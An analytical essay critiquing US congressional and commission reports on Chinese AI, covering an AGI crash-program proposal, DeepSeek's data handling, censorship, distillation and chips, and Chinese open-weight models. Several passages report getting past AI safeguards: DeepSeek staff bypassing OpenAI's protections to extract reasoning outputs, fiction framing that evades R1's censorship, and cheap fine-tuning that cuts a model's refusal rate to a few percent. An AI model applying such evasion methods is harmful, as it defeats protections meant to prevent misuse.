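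Lovely's second complaint was that the Commission did not understand AI very well. Several of his examples do appear in the Commission's technology chapter. The Commission referred to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed; ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5. It described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". It also wrote that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", which makes no sense. Lovely made mistakes too. He wrote that "ChatGPT-3" appeared several times, but the AI section contains it once. He also said the whole report had 344 endnotes, although the numbering in the technology chapter alone goes higher.

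Other mistakes in the AI section have nothing to do with AI. The Commission placed a Chinese military unit in "Fuzhou Province", but Fuzhou is a city in Fujian Province. It credited Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent with 33, 28 and 22 clusters of data centers outside China, but gave the total as 81 instead of 83. These errors suggest hurried editing as much as ignorance of AI. They do little to weaken the main findings on chips and computing power, which are based on named outside studies. But an AI specialist would probably have caught "ChatGPT-3" on a first reading, and that expertise mattered because the Commission was asking Congress to reorganize an industry around AI.

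Lovely's third criticism was of the definition of AGI, which he thought was so inconsistent that nobody could say what achieving AGI would mean. He was right that the wording was inconsistent. There is no agreed definition of AGI, but the Commission was asking Congress to base a federal program on this one.

### Does the argument need proof?

Schriver and Kuiken defended the recommendation to Axios in February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Neither offered evidence of a Chinese AGI program. Kuiken argued that the United States should always expect to be surprised by how advanced China is. He said it should not rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Schriver worried more about being "complacent and asleep at the switch" than about too little regulation.

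When the report came out, Kuiken had said that the United States would be "at a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first, according to The Washington Times. Together these statements make a reasonable argument from precaution. Governments prepare for disasters they consider unlikely, and a rival's secret program is hard to detect in time. If the harm would be permanent, even a small chance of it can justify a large expense.

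R1 lent this some support. By late January, the lag of one or two years the Commission had reported in November looked out of date. R1 was surprising evidence of what one Chinese company could do, but it did not show what the Chinese government was trying to build. Later work such as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along several other lines of progress.

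The argument also has a weakness that Kuiken made plain a few months later. The Washington Times (2025) reported his assumption that China's "best is behind the curtain" and his advice that "we should assume that at all times." Someone who follows this advice can never learn that a threat is smaller than expected, because they will take weak public evidence as a sign that the strong evidence is hidden. Intelligence analysts can give such warnings too, but they must state a likelihood and the signs that would change it. The Commission could have written that it did not know whether China was pursuing AGI and that the danger justified preparing anyway. Congress could then have weighed an honest case for the program against its cost.

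The case for a crash program might hold even if China has no AGI program. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and leading American companies say openly that they are trying to build it. If AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first, the United States has a reason to hurry whatever Beijing intends. But the report does not show that the advantage would last, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the Manhattan Project succeeded. The report also does not support the assumption that a federal program would move faster than private companies that were already in the lead and spending heavily.

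When Axios asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the US government had the capability than China's. His answer did not address the possibility that a rushed program in either country would produce a system nobody could control.

### Could the program provoke the race it was meant to win?

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree that US leadership in AGI is vital, but they call copying something as narrow as the Manhattan Project a strategic mistake. They prefer the Apollo program as a model, describing it as an effort by the whole of society. Kuiken saw the two projects as much alike because the government achieved its goal in both through contracts with industry.

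*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, raised a more serious objection. It argued that the United States could not hide such a program, because the program would need enormous data centers and a large workforce. China's leaders would see an attempt to gain decisive power over them and would have strong reasons to stop it. They could steal the model, disrupt its training through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, attack the data centers. They could also start their own crash program. The paper recommended that the United States deter rivals from seeking dominance, keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous users, and build up its own chip manufacturing.

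Sabotage might fail, however, since a developer can keep copies of its work and spread training over several sites. An attack on American soil would also risk war. And China might feel threatened by private American companies pursuing AGI even without a federal program. Still, a declared national race would remove any doubt about what the US government wanted, and a matching Chinese program could make the United States less safe even without sabotage.

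Whether an American crash program would make the United States safer depends on how likely China already is to race for AGI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that China tries to build AGI first and a 50 percent chance that it wins if it tries. The overall risk is then 10 percent. A crash program might halve China's chance of winning to 25 percent, but if it also prompts Beijing to compete, raising the chance that China tries to 60 percent, the overall risk rises to 15 percent. If China is already 90 percent likely to be racing, however, the program reduces the risk from 45 percent to at most 25 percent. Congress therefore could not judge the program without some estimate of whether China was racing, and the Commission did not give one.

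## What evidence did the DeepSeek report offer?

*DeepSeek Unmasked* relied mostly on evidence others had already published. The House Select Committee on the CCP supported its 11 pages of text with 43 notes, 40 of which cite public material such as news stories, security research, company filings and Chinese laws. The other three cite documents that only the committee holds, namely Chinese corporate records and a letter from OpenAI.

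The evidence was strongest on the app's data handling and political censorship, which researchers can test. It was weaker on how DeepSeek trained its model and obtained its chips, because a company's private actions are harder to establish. There was very little evidence of what the Chinese government intended, which is harder still to know, yet the committee often moved from one kind of claim to the next within a paragraph.

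### User data and China Mobile

The committee's first finding was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a "Chinese military company". The transfer of data to China was undisputed, because DeepSeek acknowledges it in its privacy policy. The evidence was much weaker for the role of the military company, China Mobile, a state-owned telecom carrier on a Pentagon list of such companies.

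That evidence came from Feroot Security, a Canadian firm that deciphered obscured code in DeepSeek's web login page and found links to China Mobile's systems for checking users' identity. The committee cited an Associated Press story by Tau (2025), *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, in which two academic experts confirmed the links. But none of the researchers saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. They could not rule out such transfers for other users, and they had examined only the website, not the mobile app.

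The Select Committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". This understates the gap in the evidence, since nobody had observed any transmission to China Mobile. Yet in the next paragraph the committee wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data passes through networks the Chinese government controls. One of the academics, Joel Reardon, thought the code was probably active for some users or some login methods. It might, for example, serve China Mobile's own subscribers, which would explain why the North American tests did not trigger it.

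The evidence about the mobile app was better. NowSecure (2025), a mobile security firm, tested the iPhone version and found that it transmitted data insecurely, used encryption keys written into the app and shared data with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In a second post, NowSecure reported that the app also used an outdated cipher and bypassed an Apple feature meant to block insecure connections. Krebs on Security (2025), an independent news site, described the same main faults.

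Haste is at least as good an explanation for the app's design as the sinister purpose the committee hinted at when it asked why anyone would design an app this way. A developer that wanted to spy for Beijing would have no reason to let everyone else on the network read the data.

The committee cited four laws to show that Chinese authorities can demand data from companies, but it gave no instance of officials obtaining an American's chats from DeepSeek. It concluded that the website and app are "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", then wrote in the next sentence that DeepSeek "can function" as an intelligence asset. The evidence supports only the second claim. It also applies only to DeepSeek's own services, not to copies of R1 on private machines or hosted by Microsoft.

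### Where the 85 percent figure came from

The committee's best-known figure is that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses 85 percent of its answers on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The committee introduced the figure with "It has been reported" and cited a post on the blog of Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI systems. Promptfoo's chief executive, Ian Webster, published the post on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release.

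For *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster started with questions on subjects that Beijing was likely to censor and generated more of the same kind, which gave him 1,360 prompts, about 20 per subject. He sent them to R1 through an intermediary service. Webster noticed that R1's stock political replies came without its usual written reasoning, so he counted every reply without reasoning as a refusal. He counted 1,156 refusals, about 85 percent of the replies.

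The 85 percent figure is a share of prompts that Webster picked because DeepSeek was likely to censor them. The share for ordinary questions about Taiwan or Hong Kong could be much lower. Some prompts were also requests for help with breaking the law, including one for ways around local media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. American models might have declined some of these too, but Webster had not yet run that comparison. The test may also have missed some censorship, because a slanted answer with visible reasoning would have passed.

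The refusals were also inconsistent. Ars Technica journalists tried some of the same prompts. Their article, reposted as Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, describes detailed answers to questions that Promptfoo had recorded as refused.

The Select Committee also mentioned side-by-side tests, in which DeepSeek refused to answer or repeated party positions while American models gave more balanced replies. It did not give the number of prompts, most of their wording or the versions of the models, so nobody can repeat the tests.

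There was good evidence that DeepSeek censored answers. Fortune (2025) found the censorship most active in the version hosted in China, while a small version running on a laptop answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The full model answered less openly. *R1dacted* (2025), a study from May, collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably triggered censorship in R1 and examined the behavior in copies running locally. Some of the censorship is therefore in the weights.

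Chinese rules issued in 2023 require AI services to reflect "core socialist values", which is enough to explain why a Chinese company would censor its chatbot. The committee went further and called the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information". Webster, the source of the committee's main figure, speculated instead that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum necessary to satisfy CCP controls", since simple tricks such as asking for the answer as fiction got around the censorship. A state campaign to mislead Americans would presumably have made it harder to evade.

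### Distillation from American models

The committee expressed different levels of certainty about distillation in different parts of the report. In the section heading, it referred to "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", but in the text below it called distillation "highly likely". In the next paragraph, which has no note citing a source, it stated as fact that DeepSeek's staff "infiltrated" American models under aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels. In the summary, it also called the distillation "unlawful" and described it as "stealing".

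The evidence came from American AI companies. Unnamed industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" that distillation had occurred. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs", the steps its models write out, and that these "can be used" for distillation. It had also found them using its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. It added that R1's reasoning and phrasing sometimes matched its own models'.

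The committee's finding goes further than the passage it quoted. OpenAI could observe the extraction in its own records, but in that passage it did not state that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the extracted text. The resemblance between the models suggests that it did, but can have other causes. Users had noticed in January that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told the Associated Press that DeepSeek had most likely trained on millions of ChatGPT conversations. O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, pointed out that chatbots also make things up. Plenty of text written by ChatGPT was also on the open web by then, where any developer might have collected it.

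Still, most outside experts thought distillation had probably happened. Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell University, considered it likely but expected proof to be hard to find. According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft believed the accounts belonged to people connected with DeepSeek. This was not fully independent confirmation, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. OpenAI had not published its proof.

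OpenAI was in the best position to know what happened, but it also had a strong motive to complain because DeepSeek was offering a similar product for much less. Gizmodo objected to OpenAI's influence on the report and noted that the company had a reputation for taking other people's content without permission. The committee named OpenAI as its source and quoted it at length, which was fair to readers, but did not mention that OpenAI stood to gain.

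Even if DeepSeek did distill OpenAI's models, it may be inaccurate to call this "stealing" or "unlawful". DeepSeek would have broken OpenAI's terms of use, which are a contract. Princeton CITP's *It Wasn't Me* (2025), a discussion among technology policy scholars, expressed serious doubts that current law treats such distillation as theft. OpenAI would struggle to claim ownership of its models' outputs, since the US Copyright Office protects AI-generated material only when a person has contributed enough to it.

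### Nvidia's chips

The committee based its chip figures on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100 and the weaker H800 and H20. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought 10,000 older A100s. The committee reported the total of about 60,000 as "at least 60,000", which turned a rough estimate into a minimum.

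| Chip | Estimated number | How a Chinese buyer could have obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before any controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Nvidia made it to comply with the first controls and could sell it in China until the US tightened them |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal to sell in China until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not legally for sale in China without a license |

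The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted from export" to China. That was accurate, but the legal question is whether they were restricted when DeepSeek got them. By this estimate, only the H100s, a sixth of the total, clearly raise the question of smuggling. Even those may not have been in China, because Patel and colleagues wrote only that DeepSeek had "access" to them and that the chips were in multiple locations. High-Flyer also used the shared chips for trading.

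The estimate does not show that DeepSeek needed banned chips to train its model. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model R1 was built on. Epoch AI, a research institute, checked the arithmetic. V3's training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and each trillion took about 180,000 hours of chip time. This comes to 2.66 million hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 an hour, close to DeepSeek's own figure. By these figures, the run lasted about 55 days and used a fifth of the H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to the company. But the figures come from DeepSeek and exclude the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had withheld the amount of computing power used for R1 to hide how many chips it had.

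The Select Committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Reuters, whose story the committee cited, was more cautious in its headline, reporting that Singapore had charged three people with fraud and that media had linked the case to Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore, but an open investigation is not evidence that it had.

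A chart in the report shows that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell after the export controls while Singapore's rose. Yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of the company's revenue, and the committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting the rest of what was sold there. Nvidia said that products sold through Singapore went to "other locations, including the United States and Taiwan, not to China", and that it followed the government's export rules "to the letter" (Claims Journal, 2025). Many companies buy through an office in one country for delivery to another, so the chart is consistent with either explanation. Sales records could settle the matter, and the committee asked Nvidia for the names of large customers in 11 Asian countries.

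### Ties to the Chinese state

The committee's evidence of state involvement was mostly associations. DeepSeek is in a state-subsidized technology zone in Hangzhou whose official plans invoke "Xi Jinping Thought", the ideology of China's leader. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms. DeepSeek and High-Flyer also had ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, and to state-linked hardware suppliers. In its summary, the committee added that China-affiliated social media accounts had celebrated R1. It credited this finding to the research firm Graphika but gave no supporting note and did not discuss it again.

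These ties make it easier to believe that DeepSeek would cooperate if Beijing asked. They don't show that Beijing directed the company to collect data, copy American models or release R1. Many Chinese technology companies probably have similar connections, and American ones often have past links to military-funded professors and have received local tax breaks. The committee did not compare DeepSeek with other companies, so readers cannot tell whether its ties were unusually close. The committee concluded that Americans were using a system "designed to serve the CCP," but its evidence shows only that DeepSeek had the opportunity to do so.

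### How certainty grew in retelling

The committee's two parties issued separate press releases on 16 April. The majority's was *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) and the minority's was *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Much of the text is identical, including a misspelling of the founder's name, but their statements on distillation differ by one important word.

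| Subject | Report | Majority's press release | Minority's press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | "highly likely" | DeepSeek "was trained" on unlawfully obtained material | DeepSeek "was likely trained" on it |
| Censorship | 85% of cases on sensitive topics | "More than 85%" of responses | No figure |
| User data | Goes to China by DeepSeek's "own admission" | DeepSeek "covertly funnels" it to the Communist Party | Same as the majority's |
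| Ideology | The zone where DeepSeek is located follows Xi Jinping Thought | The company itself is "ideologically aligned" with it | Same as the majority's |
| Nvidia's modified chip | A response to the 2022 controls | A response to the October 2023 controls | Not mentioned |

ODNI's likelihood scale has no "highly likely". Its closest terms, "very likely" and "highly probable", are one level above the Democrats' "likely". The Republicans dropped the uncertainty, and Moolenaar said in the same release that "we now know" DeepSeek had exploited American models. The Democrats were more careful, but like the Republicans, they described something as covert that DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy.

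News outlets and policy groups also altered the claims they repeated. Taipei Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek altered or suppressed "up to 85 percent of responses", without limiting this to sensitive topics. The Indian news agency ANI picked up that story under the headline *US House Committee finds 85% of DeepSeek AI chatbot replies filtered* (2025), which credited the committee with the number. The figure was Webster's and applied only to a set of provocative prompts. On chips, FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025) reported that the committee had accused DeepSeek of obtaining them illicitly. The law firm Mintz (2025) kept the word "potentially" for distillation but stated without qualification that DeepSeek had used export-controlled chips. Mintz may simply have followed the committee's section headings, which differ in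 the same way.

The report opens by quoting an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive", who said that the American lead in AI was not 18 months but "closer to three months". The committee did not say which models the executive had compared, and it did not adopt the figure as a finding. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* nevertheless presented it as the committee's "key assessment". Other accounts, including *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025), attributed it correctly.

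Three months was a defensible guess. In January, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had put the lead at three to six months, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1, which it roughly matched. But by then OpenAI had shared results for o3, a much stronger model, so the size of the lead depended on which models one compared.

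In a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) dropped the remaining caution, writing that the 2025 report had "detailed" how DeepSeek steals intellectual property and runs on restricted chips. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the committee that April, kept "highly likely" but named OpenAI's models as the source of R1, while the original finding had referred only to leading American models.

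### Reactions in spring 2025

DeepSeek did not answer the accusations. It had not replied to the Associated Press in January or February or to reporters when the report came out, and Huot-Marchand had heard nothing from it by 1 May. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond either. The Week's *US House Committee brands China’s DeepSeek ‘profound threat’* (2025) reports that Beijing had earlier criticized other countries' restrictions on DeepSeek as politicizing trade and technology. The company's silence proves nothing, but it left the public without DeepSeek's explanation of the purchased accounts or the China Mobile code.

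Independent specialists worried more about what the accusations left out. At a House hearing eight days before the report's release, witnesses warned lawmakers not to dismiss Chinese advances as imitation, according to Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). Huot-Marchand quoted a March study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, according to which DeepSeek had sometimes used ideas American companies already knew but had also made real breakthroughs. She also quoted Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who had told the hearing that American AI companies collect users' data too and do not explain how they use it.

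The Select Committee partly agreed that DeepSeek had made breakthroughs. Its findings called R1 an "imitation AI model", but its recommendations described DeepSeek as a warning that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating". Both descriptions can be true of one company, but they point to different policies, because better protection against distillation would slow an imitator much more than an innovator.

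### The distillation finding, rewritten

The committee's finding on distillation takes up one sentence in its summary. Under the analytic standards, and with only the evidence that was public in April 2025, it might have read like this:

DeepSeek likely used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1, in breach of OpenAI's terms of use. Confidence in this judgement is moderate. The main evidence is a letter in which OpenAI says DeepSeek employees bypassed its safeguards and extracted reasoning outputs. OpenAI has direct access to its account records, but no independent party has examined them, and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and could benefit from restrictions on it. Other US companies report high confidence that distillation occurred but have not published their evidence. The case would be much weaker if OpenAI misidentified the account holders or if they were not acting for DeepSeek. R1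 may instead resemble OpenAI's models because DeepSeek trained it on ChatGPT text from the open web, but this would not explain the account activity. DeepSeek may also have used OpenAI's models only to grade and filter its own data, which would explain the activity but not all of the resemblance. Records showing that the extracted text matched R1's training data would make the judgement more likely, while a successful attempt by outside researchers to reproduce R1 without such text would make it less likely. The available information does not show how much OpenAI's outputs added to R1's abilities.

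"Likely" is weaker than the committee's wording. OpenAI's evidence about the accounts is strong if accurate, but it takes an inference to get from extracting outputs to training on them. An analyst who had seen the records might reasonably choose "very likely". The new version also leaves out the word "stealing", which is a legal and moral judgement, and the story about aliases and bank accounts, for which the committee gave no source.

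A member of Congress reading this version would learn that the finding depends heavily on OpenAI, which has a commercial interest, and could ask the company for the records before voting on a bill. Researchers would know what evidence to look for. The public could hold the committee to one definite claim, instead of having to choose among "potential", "highly likely" and plain assertion.

But the rewritten finding is about ten times as long, and few reporters would quote it. The 55 to 80 percent range behind "likely" may look more scientific than it is, since nobody calculated it. Some readers would take "moderate confidence" as a reason to do nothing, even though a probable breach by a major competitor could justify improving security immediately. Leaving out the aliases and payment channels would also keep other AI companies from learning what to look for in their own accounts.

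## What did the November 2026 reports say about Chinese open-weight models?

In November 2026 the Commission and the Select Committee urged Congress to restrict Chinese open-weight models in sensitive work. The Commission would allow such uses after a security review. The Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee would bar the models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The two House committees produced the most detailed evidence yet of how American companies use Chinese AI. They had weaker evidence for their larger claims that Beijing is spreading the models to make others dependent on them and that a six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds" in critical areas.

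### The Commission's annual report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its report on 18 November. One of its ten chapters covers China's use of data, and another covers the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to models.

The Commission's view on chips has changed little since 2024. It found that Huawei and other Chinese companies still trail Nvidia and AMD, and that China is also behind in memory, chipmaking tools and software. It called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). This explanation is plausible because, without the controls, Chinese companies could buy chips from Nvidia that Huawei cannot make. Chinese companies were still using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centers in places such as Malaysia,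 two years after the Commission described that loophole. The Commerce Department issued rules to close it the week the report came out.

The Commission also proposed requiring anyone who sells advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs, according to *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. This would protect American supply, but it would not require a check on what a Chinese buyer planned to do with the chips. It may also have little immediate effect. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the third quarter, but its interim chief executive said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

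The Commission warned that Chinese open-weight models could pose data and cybersecurity risks. It wants an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization for Chinese models used in critical infrastructure, national security work and specified uses of sensitive personal data. It also wants fuller disclosure of where models come from. The time limit makes sense because a reviewer who has cleared one version of a model knows little about the next version.

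The data chapter followed an August report on the same subject. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, the Commission argued in that report that American AI companies had nearly exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from factories, businesses and the physical world that nobody can copy from a website. The Commission thought this data could give China an advantage in robot software. In November it proposed a national data initiative and a ban on transferring sensitive personal data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even with the person's consent.

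The Commission's researchers had also moved away from the 2024 picture of a race to AGI. The Commission's March working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), distinguished AGI from "general AI", which it described as China's term for broadly capable systems meant to serve industry and raise productivity. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the Select Committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI (Chan (2026)). If he is right, cheap models that spread quickly may serve Beijing's aims better than a single breakthrough.

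### The House inquiry

The House committees announced their inquiry on 29 April 2026, a week after the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, had already reached a conclusion when the committees sent Airbnb and Anysphere their first letters. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) includes a statement that the two companies' decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

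The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee added the food delivery company DoorDash to their inquiry in July. Over seven months, they collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies, whose representatives also briefed them. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. They published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

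The committees described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". They chose companies they already knew were using Chinese models, so the cases show how businesses use the models but not how many do.

### What the companies disclosed

The first of the committees' five findings was that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy but are hard to track. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives most of the numbers. It was published by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read roughly the first 20 pages.

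Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

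DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. The total, at least $125,000, could still be small for a company of its size. But spending is a poor measure of how much companies use these models. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, since the weights are free.

These details are more informative than the committees' broadest figure, that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading online repository over the past year. Downloads are a poor measure of use because a model downloaded once may be used millions of times or not at all. The figure is also weak evidence about the American economy unless it covers only American users.

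The second finding was that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Outside the committees, Williams (2026) similarly warned in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

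### Distillation and purchased data

The third finding was that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. The main public support is an 8 September advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies judged that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. That judgment leaves real doubt about whether the government knew, and awareness alone would not show that it ordered the campaigns.

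The advisory is better evidence than OpenAI's 2025 letter because the agencies do not compete with DeepSeek. But it supports the claim that the campaigns happened more than the claim that "much" of Chinese progress depended on them. Measuring that dependence would require an estimate of how good the models would have been without the extracted text.

In the same finding, the committees cited a Forbes report that American data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. They did not present the report as confirmed. If the figure is right, some of China's progress came from ordinary purchases.

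### Is the dependence deliberate?

The fourth finding was that open-weight distribution is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". In their foreword, the chairmen offered several pieces of evidence:

- China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".
- Researchers at a state academy described an approach that combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".
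- State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading developers survive heavy losses.
- Under newer licenses, certain big corporate customers must agree their own terms with the developer. Beijing is also reported to have weighed limits on foreign access to its most advanced models.

The State Council's instruction is good evidence that the government wants Chinese models to spread. But most governments want their industries to have influence abroad, and the quoted words do not mention dependence. The academy researchers come closest to describing a plan to create dependence, but they may have been advising officials or explaining what companies were already doing. Losses do not prove there was such a plan either, since American AI developers have also lost heavily while seeking customers.

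Other researchers disagree about the state's role. *China's drive toward self-reliance* (2025), from the German think tank MERICS, finds that state support went mainly to chips and software frameworks, and that AI models received much less direct help. *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, from the newsletter sinocities, questions whether farsighted government promotion explains why Chinese models are open. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian research institute Takshashila, finds several independent reasons for the openness. But it also predicts that Beijing will begin restricting access around late 2028, once conditions such as reliance on Chinese models are in place, which partly supports the committees' warning.

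The committees' theory is also hard to disprove, because they treat both free releases and possible restrictions as signs of the same plan. A government might withhold a powerful model because it feared misuse, without any wish to exploit foreign customers. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) described Beijing weighing the security risks of open release against the benefits for innovation. Better evidence of a strategy would be an order to publish weights, a subsidy that depended on publication, or a company that wanted to keep its weights private and was overruled.

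The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that the Chinese government encourages open release and welcomes the influence it brings. That may be enough to justify a response. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that wide adoption would give the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

How much leverage Beijing has is less clear. The chairmen compared Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. But DoorDash told them it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the hardest case, a model built into a larger system, might take up to six months. Beijing also cannot recall downloaded weights, though it could withhold newer versions.

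### Has China's lag disappeared?

The fifth finding was that the risks are growing as the models improve. The committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A test without such topics would miss this.

The committees also found military interest in the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. Anyone can download open weights, so these records do not show that the developers helped the military. The committees had more direct evidence of military contact with Zhipu, a Beijing developer on the Entity List. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber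 Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, though what they discussed is not public.

Zhipu's newest open-weight model was also the basis for the chairmen's claim that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. In September, an American developer, which the chairmen did not name in their foreword, reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) by itself. The developer rated the model's ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

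This comparison is a weak measure of the lag. It implies a lag of at least five months, since Mythos Preview must have existed before anyone decided to withhold it. Five months is hardly different from six, or from the seven that Mahmood gave the Select Committee in April as the usual estimate for Chinese AI in general. The example also covers only one ability, while the chairmen wrote of critical "areas". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, but that ranks it only against other open-weight models, not the best American ones.

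The chairmen's use of "safely" suggests a stronger argument, that a lag protects the United States only if American defenders can use the time and the trailing model is harmless when it arrives. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and its safeguards are easy to remove. According to the committees, an estimated $4,400 would be enough to cut the share of requests it refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. CNAS had likewise recommended judging the danger by what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are.

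The chairmen's example from South Korea also concerns misuse, not the lag. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Rather than say the lag is gone, the chairmen could defensibly say that a Chinese open-weight model had matched the exploit-building ability of an American model withheld only five months before, which is alarming enough.

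In an April report on chips, the House Select Committee on China had itself written that weaknesses in chipmaking left China with "lagging model capabilities". Chinese AI could still lag in general while one model did unusually well at hacking.

### What the committees recommended

The committees' 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, which would address the reason companies choose Chinese ones. The committees also want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With either measure, Cursor's customers might have learned about Moonshot's model without an outside developer discovering it.

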